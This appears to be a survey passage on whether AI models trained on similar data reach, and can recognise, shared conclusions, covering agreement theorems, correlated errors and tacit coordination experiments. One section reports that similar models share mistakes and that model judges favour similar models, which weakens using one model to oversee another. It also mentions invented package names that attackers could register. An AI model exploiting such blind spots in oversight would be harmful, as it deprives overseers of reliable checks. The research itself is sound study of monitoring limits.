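Alice and Bob cannot solve the problem by both choosing the best plan, because there isn't one. Suppose they say Yes as long as the digits are compatible with "no 1s, or exactly two, both among the first 100 digits". This plan takes one switch and succeeds in every world where the plan for "no 1s" does, and in some others. But each later cut-off covers still more worlds. If Alice uses a cut-off of 100 digits and Bob uses 200, they will disagree when there are exactly two 1s and the second is the 150th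 digit. Even learners with identical evidence therefore need to agree on a plan beforehand or have a convention of the kind Lewis wanted to explain.

### Fitting a training run into the theory

The whole training process is the most natural thing to treat as the learner, and its evidence is the data it has processed so far. Engineers can save copies of the model at intervals and ask each one the same question. They might count the answer as Yes when the model gives Yes a probability above 90 per cent, and count a switch whenever the answer changes from one copy to the next.

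In Namachivayam's theory, evidence is always true, but a sentence in a training corpus may be false. Reading that a bridge opened in 1932 rules out only the worlds where the corpus lacks that sentence, so the bridge may still have opened in 1933. The possible worlds should therefore be possible streams of data, and the hypotheses should be claims about the stream, such as "every question in this corpus begins with the auxiliary of its main clause". Drawing conclusions about bridges requires an assumption about how reliable the corpus is.

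Switches fit networks less well. A learner's answer in the theory depends only on its evidence, whereas a network's answer also depends on the random seed and the order of the data. Engineers could fix the seed and treat the order as part of the evidence. But ordinary training doesn't limit how often the answer may change, and the number of changes counted depends on the threshold and on how often engineers save a copy of the network. A switching tolerance makes more sense as a policy imposed on a system's announcements. For example, the operator of a monitoring system might allow it to withdraw an alarm only twice.

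Training also stops, while the theorems are about what a learner settles on if evidence keeps arriving. If training ends after a million 0s, the model may go on answering "no 1s" even if the next digit would have been a 1. Its answer is final only because it has stopped learning. The theorems better fit a developer who trains each new version on a growing corpus, where a switch is a new version that reverses the previous version's answer. An agent that keeps reading a log after its training would also fit.

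Noise is a more serious difficulty because the invariance theorem does not apply to learners whose data only make a hypothesis more or less probable. Applying it to them would require extending the theory to random samples.

Partly overlapping corpora are easier to handle. Suppose two systems learn from the same public corpus and each also has private data. Any proposition that is 2-open given the public corpus alone is 2-open for both systems, since private data only add to what each can verify. So anything a learner could inductively know from the public corpus can become common inductive knowledge between them if they use a plan that ignores the private data.

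Private data may let Alice and Bob do better if their private collections bear on the same facts. But if any collection of Alice's could occur with any of Bob's, a shared verdict cannot depend on private data, just as it could not depend on two unrelated sequences of digits. C(P) is then exactly what they could know from the public corpus.

Such a plan requires both systems to know which documents they have in common. Namachivayam assumes this in his models, but the assumption fails when developers keep their training data secret. Not knowing each other's exact tolerances is less of a problem, because plans that need one switch collectively cover all of L(P) when everyone has the same evidence.

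Finally, nothing signals that the learners have settled, so two systems that agree today may disagree later. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) deals with a similar problem for agents who exchange messages and can fall in and out of agreement. It defines "lasting agreement" as a state in which further exchanges could never change what the agents report as their best action.

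### Inductive bias and switching tolerance

The main obstacle to applying the theorem is that an inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses, whereas a switching tolerance is a limit on the number of mind changes.

In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, two rules for forming questions agreed on every example question the models saw. Let P be "the language follows the rule about the main auxiliary". Every world where P is true has a counterpart where the language follows the other rule and the training data are the same. No learner can tell the two worlds apart, however many switches it accepts, so C(P) is empty for every choice of tolerances. The models generalised anyway, and not always in the same way. The theorem holds here, but it does not help to predict what the models will do.

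Suppose instead that later data could distinguish the rules. Then it takes one switch to decide the proposition that every question in the stream fits the rule about the main auxiliary, and one switch to decide the same proposition about the first-auxiliary rule. While the data fit both rules, a learner that accepts one switch has inductive reason to believe each proposition. Namachivayam's theory does not rank the two propositions, but a bias does. Two systems can have the same tolerance and opposite biases, so a theorem about tolerances does not cover most of the differences between real systems.

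A restriction bias can even break the invariance. A program that can only divide the plane with straight lines will never propose a curve, however many times it can revise its hypothesis. It is like the version of Alice who never thought to ask whether there were no leaks, so her exact tolerance affected C(P).

The result can still reasonably be read more widely, because the proof uses the learners' standards only to show that each learner can inductively know P throughout the union of P's 2-open subsets. Any other standards that allow this would give the same C(P). A preference bias that affects only the order in which a learner tries hypotheses might well allow it.

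For example, suppose two learners watch the same digits, know that there are at most two 1s, and want to know how many there are. Alice always reports the number of 1s so far. Bob strongly prefers "exactly two" and reports it for the first hundred digits whatever he sees, then switches to Alice's method. Both settle on the truth in every world, so anyone who knows their methods knows in advance that they will eventually agree. Their biases affect how long this takes and how often they change their minds, but not their final answer. The result resembles Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about people whose priors do not rule out each other's possibilities.

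But this argument requires a proof that both methods eventually reach the right answer, and an ordinary training run has no such proof. The argument also holds only in the limit. If the data stop after fifty digits without a 1, Alice says "none" and Bob says "exactly two". The wider reading is therefore a plausible account of what learners with different biases could come to know together, given enough evidence, but it does not predict whether two finished models will give the same answer.

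### What could serve as a witness

Under Lewis's second condition, a witness W must indicate to everyone that everyone has reason to believe W, as Ann and Ben's conversation did.

A public corpus does poorly by this standard. Suppose two models were trained on an encyclopedia, and let W be the fact that a certain page appears in it. The page does not indicate which models were trained on it. One developer may have filtered it out, and nothing in the other developer's model would reveal this. A model might have learned from other documents that developers generally use the encyclopedia, but its reason to believe that the other model was trained on the page would come from those documents rather than from W. Even the first condition is doubtful, because a model's weights include no list of the documents it was trained on.

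A published log can do better if the designers guarantee that every agent eventually reads every entry, and the agents have reason to believe this guarantee. An entry then indicates to each reader that all the others have read it or will do so. This is the co-occurrence condition of Gonczarowski and Moses. If agents may skip entries, an entry does not indicate to its readers that the others have seen it. Adding receipts to the log does not help, for the same reason that the hikers' confirmations did not.

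Agents can also share a specification. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes two that are already in use. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, covers how an agent connects to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, covers how agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. Let W be the fact that two agents are exchanging valid Agent2Agent messages. Both take part in the exchange, and each valid message is evidence that its sender follows the format, so W meets the second condition about as well as a conversation does.

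The weak point is the third condition, that W indicates P. An exchange in the right format indicates very little about what either agent concludes from its data. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* similarly argues that a protocol layer without rules for sound strategy will turn whatever agents happen to do into standard practice.

A specification could also name a question and a log, and state exactly which entries call for a Yes. Agents that followed it would have the joint plan that Alice and Bob lacked in the digits example. Their different biases would no longer matter for that question, because they would follow the specification instead of their own judgement. But the people writing it would have to choose the questions beforehand, and each agent would still need a reason to believe that the others comply.

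### Agreement between agents with different priors

Recent theories of agreement between AI agents mostly start from Aumann's theorem and weaken its assumptions. The common prior is the obvious assumption to question. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning auditable, notes that even agents built from the same base model only approximate a common prior, and that agents who do have one reach agreement whether or not the claim they agree on is true.

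Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with a common prior can come close to agreement quickly. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), they need on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about a thousand messages, up to a constant factor, no matter how complicated the prior is. But Aaronson's agents update their beliefs perfectly, which may take far more computation than any real system has.

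*Tractable Agreement Protocols* therefore relies on calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the events to which it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. In a conversation, each agent's forecasts must stay calibrated even when we group them by what the other agent has just said. The agents don't need the same prior, because their forecasts are checked against observed outcomes. This works better for repeated forecasts with feedback than for a single hypothesis that nobody can ever confirm.

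What agents tell each other also matters, as Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show with a small puzzle. Three fair coins each show +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, Bob sees b₂, and they must choose between actions 0 and 1. The probability that action 1 is right is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the coins show +1, −1 and +1. The probability is 0.45, so action 0 is better. If Alice and Bob tell each other only which action they prefer, Alice says action 1 because her probability is 0.70. Bob's is 0.55, so he says action 1 too. Alice learns nothing from this, because he would have said the same if his coin had shown +1. They agree on the worse action in every round. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice infers Bob's coin from his 0.55, calculates the probability of 0.45 and chooses action 0.

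If they share only their preferences, they choose the worse action in a quarter of all cases. Exchanging probabilities works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities language models stated were often no more useful than actions alone until a bias correction calibrated the probabilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each objective gives each of D possible states a score between 0 and 1. The group succeeds if, with high probability, every pair of agents has expected scores within ε of each other on every objective.

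The agents may start with different priors. They exchange messages, and each message can rule out states for those who receive it. They continue until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, adopt that prior, and then proceed as Aaronson's agents do. Nayebi proved that the total number of messages is at most of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term is the cost of finding a common prior, and it can be enormous. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about a billion, and two agents with a single objective might need billions of messages.

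Nayebi also proved that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication under any protocol. For a narrower class of protocols, the minimum also grows with D times the distance between the agents' priors. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI systems with every human value at once is intractable and recommends choosing a small set of objectives.

In Nayebi's framework, agents with different standards need more messages to reach agreement. In Namachivayam's theory, differences between tolerances remove no worlds from C(P) as long as every tolerance is at least 1. These results are compatible because Nayebi counts messages, while C(P) depends only on what learners could eventually know. The theories also define success differently, since Nayebi's agents can agree on expected scores that are badly wrong.

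| Theory | How standards may differ | What agents know about each other | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | Not at all (common prior) | Partitions and posteriors | None required | Equal posteriors |
| *Tractable Agreement Protocols* | Freely, if forecasts are calibrated | Messages | Several rounds | Approximate agreement |
| Nayebi | Different priors | Partitions | Possibly very many messages | Approximate agreement, probably |
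| Namachivayam | Different tolerances | Information bases and tolerances | A plan agreed beforehand | The same final verdict, and Yes only if P is true |

Nayebi and Namachivayam relax the assumption of shared standards in different ways, but both assume that everyone knows what evidence everyone else could receive. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi instead assumes that they can draw samples from each other's priors, as a simple theory of mind. Disagreements about rare events are then hard to detect. If two agents differ only about something with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples to discover this.

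In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask how much two models will disagree if developers train them separately on different samples from the same source. Neither model needs to know anything about the other. They measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Averaging the predictions gives a mean squared error that is lower than the average of the two models' errors by exactly a quarter of that disagreement. So if averaging would barely reduce the error, the models' predictions must already be close.

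The average of two neural networks of size k is itself a network of size 2k. Let R(k) be the lowest error that any network of size k can achieve, and suppose that each model's error is within s of this minimum. Then:

disagreement ≤ 4 × (R(k) − R(2k) + s)

Suppose doubling the size would reduce the lowest error only from 0.100 to 0.098, and both models are as good as their size allows. The disagreement is then at most 0.008, so their predictions typically differ by no more than about 0.09. The models can agree this closely without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all the available components are useless, so combining a few of them gives predictions that are consistently poor and nearly identical.

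Of these results, this one is closest to ordinary training because it covers noisy data and finished models. But both developers must draw on the same source, and the result bounds only the average disagreement over that source. Kinds of sentences that never occur there don't count toward the average, so two models could satisfy the bound and still give different answers about the unicorn who doesn't sing.

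## Whether AI systems trained on similar data reach the same conclusions

Two models can learn from the same data, be equally accurate in tests, and still give different answers about a particular person. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives the usual definition of "predictive multiplicity", which a prediction problem has when some model is almost as accurate as the best one but gives a different answer in at least one case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured this for programs that predict whether defendants will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. These outcomes are hard to predict, and on five datasets the baseline models were wrong in about 33 to 38 per cent of new cases.

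D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described underspecified training procedures, which can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on new kinds of data. The 50 copies that Qin and colleagues trained to form questions are an example. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance can make conflicting predictions for the same patient.

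### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models diverge when they share a corpus, architecture and training procedure. They compared five copies of each of five models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they checked how much the copies differed in the probabilities assigned to each possible next word.

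The copies start out alike because they all give every word roughly the same probability. Between training steps 16 and 256 they become much more alike, as they learn how common each word is but do not yet use the rest of the sentence. Then they begin to use context, each in its own way, and diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that, copies of the larger models slowly become more alike again, while copies of the smallest models end up about as different as they were at the start.

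The copies get steadily better at predicting text throughout training, so for part of it they become more accurate and less alike at the same time. Agreement on individual words also varies widely around the average. By the end, the copies agree well on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but they differ more on rare words than they did before training.

More data may not remove the remaining disagreement. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studied networks trained on artificial datasets so that they can make predictions from a new dataset immediately. Disagreement among four separately trained copies fell quickly at first, but after that it fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent of predictions for one architecture and from 6.7 to 3.7 per cent for another.

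### Shared mistakes

Accurate models agree on most questions because they answer them correctly, so researchers compare the models' mistakes to find out whether they have anything more in common.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

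Such overlap can affect job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

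(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 49 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, which makes 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not just their final choices.)

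Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another. When nine models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

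### How much agreement to expect by chance

These results depend on what counts as chance agreement. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones right. Their answers to any given question are independent. Both have an overall accuracy of 70 per cent, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that they will be both right or both wrong 58 per cent of the time. The true figure is 66 per cent, even though neither model influences the other and they share no special weakness.

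In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used and estimated the difficulty of each question. After accounting for difficulty, they found that most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend.

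The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model picks the same wrong option, the calculation counts that option as hard to reject, and the shared mistake no longer looks surprising. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement, some set of assumptions about the questions and models makes the answers look independent. They also showed that the choice of models matters. When they analysed only OpenAI models, which probably have much in common, the correlations looked like noise, but they appeared once models from other companies were added.

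Whatever we call the cause, two models chose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Someone who relies on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes will miss those cases.

### Agreement on falsehoods

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then:

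false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent errors, and the second is the effect of correlation. Here are some examples for two equally accurate models:

| False claims each model accepts | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

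The two positive correlations, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found with one method of reading the models' internal activations. Their experiments covered 15 models from five families. Choosing a checker from another family lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with this method, and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. The table suggests that choosing a more accurate checker helps more than choosing a less closely related one.

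In some comparisons based on the models' written answers, as many as 37 per cent of the claims both models accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

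Newer, more accurate models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three frontier models from different providers judged other models' answers with 91 to 93 per cent accuracy. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

This limits the benefit of polling several models. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

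In other subjects, consensus is a much better guide. A panel of four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. In one of these, all four gave the energy of a reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. The form of the question also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found hardly any questions from the same science test that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form, but found some when the models had to write their own answers.

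Models can also appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that all four tested models answered with D, although the official answer is B. As models improve, flawed questions should make up a growing share of those they all appear to get wrong, which could explain part of the trend Goel and colleagues observed.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five frontier models sometimes called for nonexistent software packages when they wrote code. The researchers checked the names against the official registries and found 104 that all five models had invented, so flawed answer keys cannot explain the agreement. An attacker may be able to register such a name and fill the package with malicious code.

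The five models have no common inductive knowledge that these packages exist, because the packages do not exist. Common knowledge in Lewis's sense can be of something false, but the models lack that too, because inventing a name gives a model no reason to believe anything about the other models. Even when all five models name a real package, their matching answers show only the weakest kind of agreement, like that of students who each think they alone know the instructor will be late.

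### Answers to open-ended questions

Many questions have no single right answer, so models could differ widely without any of them making a mistake. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 such questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the highest score, and answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

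Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with those of answers to unrelated questions. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

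They also tested 15 newer models on twelve topics. In that test, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river, but time was one of the least varied topics. Changing the prompt alone made the answers more diverse.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. On several creativity tests, answers from different models varied much less than answers from different people. This is better evidence of convergence, though it covers only those tests. It is not clear that convergence is increasing. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures and found that models from 2024 to 2026 increasingly repeated themselves but did not become more similar to one another overall.

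Lewis and Sugden explained customs by people's tendency to find the same patterns salient. If most models give a river as their first metaphor for time, they have a similar tendency, and two models asked to choose the same metaphor without communicating might well succeed. But their success would be evidence of a shared habit, not of any knowledge about time.

### Similar representations

Models might also converge in how they represent their inputs internally. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture and training data or one learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

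There are several ways to measure how similarly two models represent the same inputs. A local measure takes each input, lists the other inputs that each model represents as most similar to it, and counts how many appear on both lists. A global measure compares the two models' patterns of similarity among all the inputs.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. To correct for this, they shuffled how inputs were matched between the two models and used the resulting scores as a baseline. Most of the global convergence disappeared after this correction. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

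Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the global convergence. They show that correcting the disputed score, which is a maximum over many layers, can make the effect disappear. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

Models with very similar representations could still reach different conclusions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented problems alike but reasoned about them differently. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also disputes that similar representations imply a single underlying reality. A more modest interpretation is that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their data. For models trained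 on text, those statistics could reflect people's mistakes as well as the facts.

### Data, architecture or training method

In Namachivayam's theory, learners come to agree because their evidence bears on the same facts. Real models may instead agree because they share biases, and would then agree even where the evidence supports neither answer.

Kim and colleagues studied which features of a pair of models predict shared errors. Among the 71 models, two models chose the same wrong option 2.2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 models, the rate was 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. The regression can't separate the causes, because a company's models usually share data, design and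 training methods, and models with the same architecture may also descend from the same pretrained model.

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to avoid pairs in which one model descends directly from the other. The trend they found was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. Preliminary results with Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture for language models, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This points towards data or training methods as the cause, but Goel and colleagues leave the question open.

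Other evidence suggests that architecture makes models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data, had more similar representations than trained ones. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models on the same census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. When the researchers compared the 40 random forests with models of other types, they found that the random forests shared errors with one another. Since all the models had the same data, the method must account for the difference.

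In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) experimented with the training data. They fine-tuned a model that had completed only pretraining, its initial training on a large corpus, using general instructions and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the examples involved the five topics they later tested, but the model still favoured one comparison for each of four topics.

They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers. When they added "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it.

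Fine-tuning thus mostly strengthened preferences from pretraining. But pretraining combines a corpus, an architecture and a training objective, and the experiment does not separate their effects. A preliminary check found that how often a comparison appears in the corpus does not by itself predict whether a model will prefer it. The fine-tuning experiments also used a single base model, so they are better evidence about why that model repeats itself than about why models from different companies agree.

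To separate the causes, researchers would have to train several architectures on each of several corpora and compare the results. None of these studies does this for language models.

### Making models agree

Developers can deliberately reduce disagreement between their systems. Eaton and colleagues proved that the disagreement between separately trained networks is bounded by how much their accuracy would improve if their size were doubled. They proved a similar result for stacking, a method that trains k models and combines their predictions with weights chosen to minimise the error. If two developers independently stack k models each, their expected disagreement is at most 4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ), where Rₖ is the average error from combining k models.

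For outcomes between 0 and 1, there is always a k no larger than 2^(1/α) for which Rₖ − R₂ₖ is at most α. This guarantee is weak because a disagreement of 0.04 corresponds to an α of 0.01, so k could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Eaton and colleagues expect real learning curves to flatten much sooner, which a developer can check by plotting the curve.

For neural networks, they point out that error often falls with size n in proportion to n^(−γ), where γ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The bound on disagreement then falls at the same rate. Halving the bound takes a network four times as large if γ is 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ is 0.05. They found a faster rate for gradient boosting, which builds a model in rounds by adding small models that correct its remaining errors. Its bound halves each time the number of rounds doubles.

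Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead try to make equally accurate models agree by removing their errors. They find regions where models are biased and correct the bias using data with known answers. They also adjust the predictions of pairs of models that disagree, and correct the recorded answer in cases where no good model can predict it.

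This last step works when the recorded answer is wrong. But if the models share a mistake, the recorded answer may be right, and changing it would then make the models agree more closely by training them on the error.

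## Whether AI agents can tell that they agree

Models often give the same answer because they have similar tendencies, but a model cannot rely on the match if it has no reason to expect it. Most experiments test indirectly whether models expect to match, by rewarding a model for matching a partner. A pair can succeed because they share a witness, exchange messages, or learned the same tendencies in training. In the last case, they can match without representing each other.

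### Matching a partner in silence

People who cannot communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone as the obvious choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. They varied the instructions and measured how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer:

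| Instruction | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match an unseen partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from an unseen partner | 4% | 27% |

Habit explains most of the models' success, since copies of the same model matched 58 per cent of the time even when they had no reason to. But the models also adapted to the task. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of their answers when any positive number would do, and 78.8 per cent when they had to match. Telling a model whether its partner was an identical copy or a person changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. One Claude model matched less often when it tried to, 79 per cent of the time instead of 89.

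In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to match a partner's choice, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option listed, although the order was random and its partner might see a different option first. The models caught up with people when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

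In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partners were running the same model. The two most capable, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the Nash equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models did very badly when the players had to choose different actions, because copies tend to make the same choice. The results of Ballestero and colleagues suggest that shared habits influenced the models' choices more than the statement about their partners did, though that statement could in principle have served as a witness.

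### When habits conflict

A game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when two models have different habits. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. She can also end the game, which gains 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which gains half a point.

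In one round, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and took it to mean a dog, calling this the natural convention. Both players could see the light, as they knew from the rules, but it indicated a different animal to each. The light therefore failed Lewis's third condition, that the witness indicate the same thing to everyone.

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, the best Alice can do without a prior agreement. It gives the pair a witness, because Bob then sees the animal himself and Alice knows that he does. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases. When the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy, the model removed the wall in only about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. It evidently relied on the copy sharing a convention that it did not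 have itself.

Hayler and colleagues then gave both players a written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the players consistently removed the wall. Neither player needed to know that the other had read the instruction, because removing the wall is safe either way. But in games where partners had to develop a convention as they played, the same instruction kept them from trying.

Newer models do much better when they can write and test a program instead of choosing each move. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave agents two hours to write programs that would cooperate with unknown partners. The agents could test a program only against itself. In one game, Overcooked V2, two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, where the cooks have to form a convention during play, programs from a standard training method averaged 145 points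 with themselves and −81 with programs from separate training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with themselves and 172 with others it had written independently. Among pairs of different models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 worked together best.

Part of this success came from communication through actions. Some programs signalled a convention, checked whether the partner followed it and changed their behaviour if not. Shared training may also have helped, but Chirra and colleagues did not measure its contribution. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of the success, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens, and the programs also cooperated in two new ones. Habit alone did not make the programs compatible either, because when the researchers asked only for a high score with a copy of the program, the more capable models wrote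 programs that lost more points with other partners.

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on conventions to interpret hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. After the agents received a written description of those conventions, their programs' average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Like a shared specification, the description let both players interpret hints the same way without either having to know that the other was following the conventions.

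### Keeping track of what a partner knows

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested beliefs about beliefs more directly. Two copies of a model play, for example, a tailor and a surgeon. Each has to choose the same word as the other from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The prompts tell both players who knows whose profession, and the expected choice depends on this:

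- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always succeeded in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models agreed on the expected word in about 20 to 30 per cent of games, compared with about 6 per cent for two players choosing at random. The player who knew both professions typically failed to allow for what the other did not know. In the third situation, most models almost never succeeded unless prompted to consider what their partner knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty without that advice.

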